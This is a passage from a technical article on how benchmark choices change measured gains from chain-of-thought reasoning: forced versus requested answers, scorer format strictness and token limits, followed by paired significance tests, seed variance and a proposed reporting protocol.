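Forcing the answer can also raise a score. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 36.2% of the MATH-500 problems when Ariel and colleagues requested the answer and 50.7% when they forced it, although only 4% of the answers it gave on request were long. Leaving this model out hardly changed the share of reversed pairs. In another case, a model that had to divide 10 by ⅔ wrote "10 × 3/2" in the box instead of 15, and the scorer marked it wrong.

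As Ariel and colleagues acknowledge, the objection is right that a forced answer isn't just the requested answer with the reasoning removed. But that doesn't make the requested baseline reliable, because it depends heavily on one sentence of the prompt. Rewording that sentence reversed the order of 13% of model pairs on GSM8K with requested answers and 1% with forced ones.

Which baseline is more useful depends on how the model will run. If an application asks for an answer and accepts whatever the model returns, the requested baseline describes it better. Suppose a team can run chain-of-thought on only a third of its models and picks those with the largest gains. On MATH-500, when the chosen models were deployed with requested answers, picking by forced gains lost 13 points per model compared with picking by requested gains. A team that doesn't yet know how it will deploy can split its trial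 questions between the two baselines, which limited the worst loss on all four benchmarks.

Safety filters and rerankers often read a label's probability at a fixed position, so they already force an answer. The objection to forced answers is also much weaker for a model fine-tuned only on labels, because that model learned to produce a bare label in that position. It applies more to a model trained only on reasoning traces.

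### Unreadable answers and token limits

A scoring program can create an apparent gain from reasoning, or hide a real one, if it fails to recognize answers in one condition. When asked for only the answer, Qwen3.5-122B usually gave a bare number without the required box. On GSM8K, a strict scorer marked 11.4% of its answers to such requests correct, which put the gain from chain-of-thought at 85.4 points. With a scorer that accepted correct answers in any format, accuracy on those requests was 40.2% and the gain was 56.8 points. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on BIG-Bench Hard, the same change of scorer cut the gain over forced answers from 69.1 points to 26.4.

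Few-shot examples can raise a model's score mainly by teaching it the answer format. On BIG-Bench Hard, five examples raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict scoring, but by only 1.4 points when the scorer ignored the format. Fine-tuning also teaches the format, which may account for part of a fine-tuned model's advantage over a prompted one.

A token limit mainly penalises reasoning. Ariel and colleagues ran eight hybrid models with thinking on and a limit of 30,720 tokens, and also scored the same outputs as if the limit had been 3,072. These are the average results on MATH-500, in per cent:

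| Condition | Accuracy | Difference from requested answers |
|---|---|---|
| Requested answer, thinking off | 53.3 | – |
| Thinking on, up to 3,072 tokens | 51.7 | −1.6 |
| Thinking on, up to 30,720 tokens | 85.5 | +32.2 |

With the tighter limit, an evaluator would report that thinking slightly lowers accuracy on competition mathematics. The limit can also change how reasoning models compare with ordinary ones. *An Empirical Study of LLM Reasoning Ability Under Strict Output Length Constraint* (2025) reports that, on complex questions, reasoning models can be more accurate when the token budget is large enough, but are less accurate under a strict limit.

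### When a slight loss is noise

Suppose a fine-tuned classifier labels 870 of 1,000 comments correctly when it answers directly. Reasoning corrects 60 of its errors but makes 75 correct labels wrong, so accuracy falls from 87.0% to 85.5%. Only the 135 comments whose result changed are evidence of whether this loss would recur on new comments, because the other 865 had the same result either way.

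If reasoning made no difference on average, each changed item would be as likely to improve as to get worse, like a coin toss. The distance from an even split, in standard errors, is

z = (items spoiled − items corrected) / √(items spoiled + items corrected).

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) derives this formula from the sign test. The formula is also the basis of McNemar's test for paired yes/no outcomes. By convention, a z above about 2 counts as significant, because chance alone would produce a difference that large in either direction less than 5% of the time.

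Here z is 15/√135, or about 1.3, so a loss of this size could easily be chance. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives a version of McNemar's test with a small correction, which subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c),

where b and c are the two counts. That gives 1.45, equivalent to a z of 1.2. The table compares the example with two others that have the same loss of 1.5 points.

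| Items | Corrected | Spoiled | z | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 75 | 1.3 | −3.8 to +0.8 |
| 10,000 | 600 | 750 | 4.1 | −2.2 to −0.8 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 20 | 3.0 | −2.5 to −0.5 |

The same loss of accuracy becomes strong evidence when the test has ten times as many items, or when the model changes few of its answers, as in the last row. Readers can't tell the first row from the last by the two accuracies alone, so a study should also publish how many items reasoning corrected and how many it made wrong.

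When a study omits these counts, its accuracies still set limits on z. In the forecasting experiment of Mule and colleagues, reasoning lowered Llama's score under the order-swap rule from 261 to 238 of 869 pairs. This loss of 23 would be significant only if the result changed on fewer than about 140 pairs. If the two sets of correct pairs overlapped only as much as chance predicts, about 356 results changed and z is only 1.2. This is weak evidence that prompting Llama to reason lowered its performance. The palindrome result of Larni and colleagues is much firmer. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B made about 38 errors on 800 strings without thinking and 91 with it. At most 129 results can have changed, so z is at least 4.7.

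Besides using a larger test set, an evaluator can reduce noise by sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores. Averaging reduces prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Wang separates this from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and found that prediction noise was usually the larger of the two across many pairs of models. HumanEval, for example, has only 164 programming problems. For typical models near 50% accuracy, a difference has to reach 11 points to be significant if the comparison ignores the pairing, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with both pairing and averaging. Averaging matters especially for reasoning, because two sampled traces can lead to different labels, while the probability read from a direct answer hardly varies between runs.

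These tests don't account for the randomness of training. They can show that one set of weights does worse with reasoning, but the same recipe with another random seed might produce weights that don't. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences were more common than chance would predict on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, but they were rarer on the commonsense test HellaSwag. Because the seed's effect varies between datasets, it has to be measured. A developer can train with several seeds, calculate the reasoning gain for each and report the spread. Many of the fine-tuning studies trained each model only once, so a loss of a point or two in them is weak evidence about the method.

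### A reporting protocol

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives general recommendations for reporting tests of language models. A study of reasoning after fine-tuning also needs to do the following:

1. **Fill the grid.** Test every set of weights both directly and after reasoning, including the label-only model. If the training data contained no reasoning, state whether each example had an empty think block or none, the two formats that Twist and colleagues compared.
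2. **Force the direct answer.** Give the opening text and the token limit. Report requested answers next to the forced ones, with the exact request and the share of long replies.
3. **Count the valid traces** in the reasoning condition, and the unreadable and truncated answers in both.
4. **Give paired intervals.** Publish how many items reasoning corrected and how many it spoiled, and the spread of the gain over training seeds.
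5. **Use the metric of the intended use**, such as recall at a fixed false positive rate for a safety filter, or a score that requires the same verdict in both orders for a model that compares two options.
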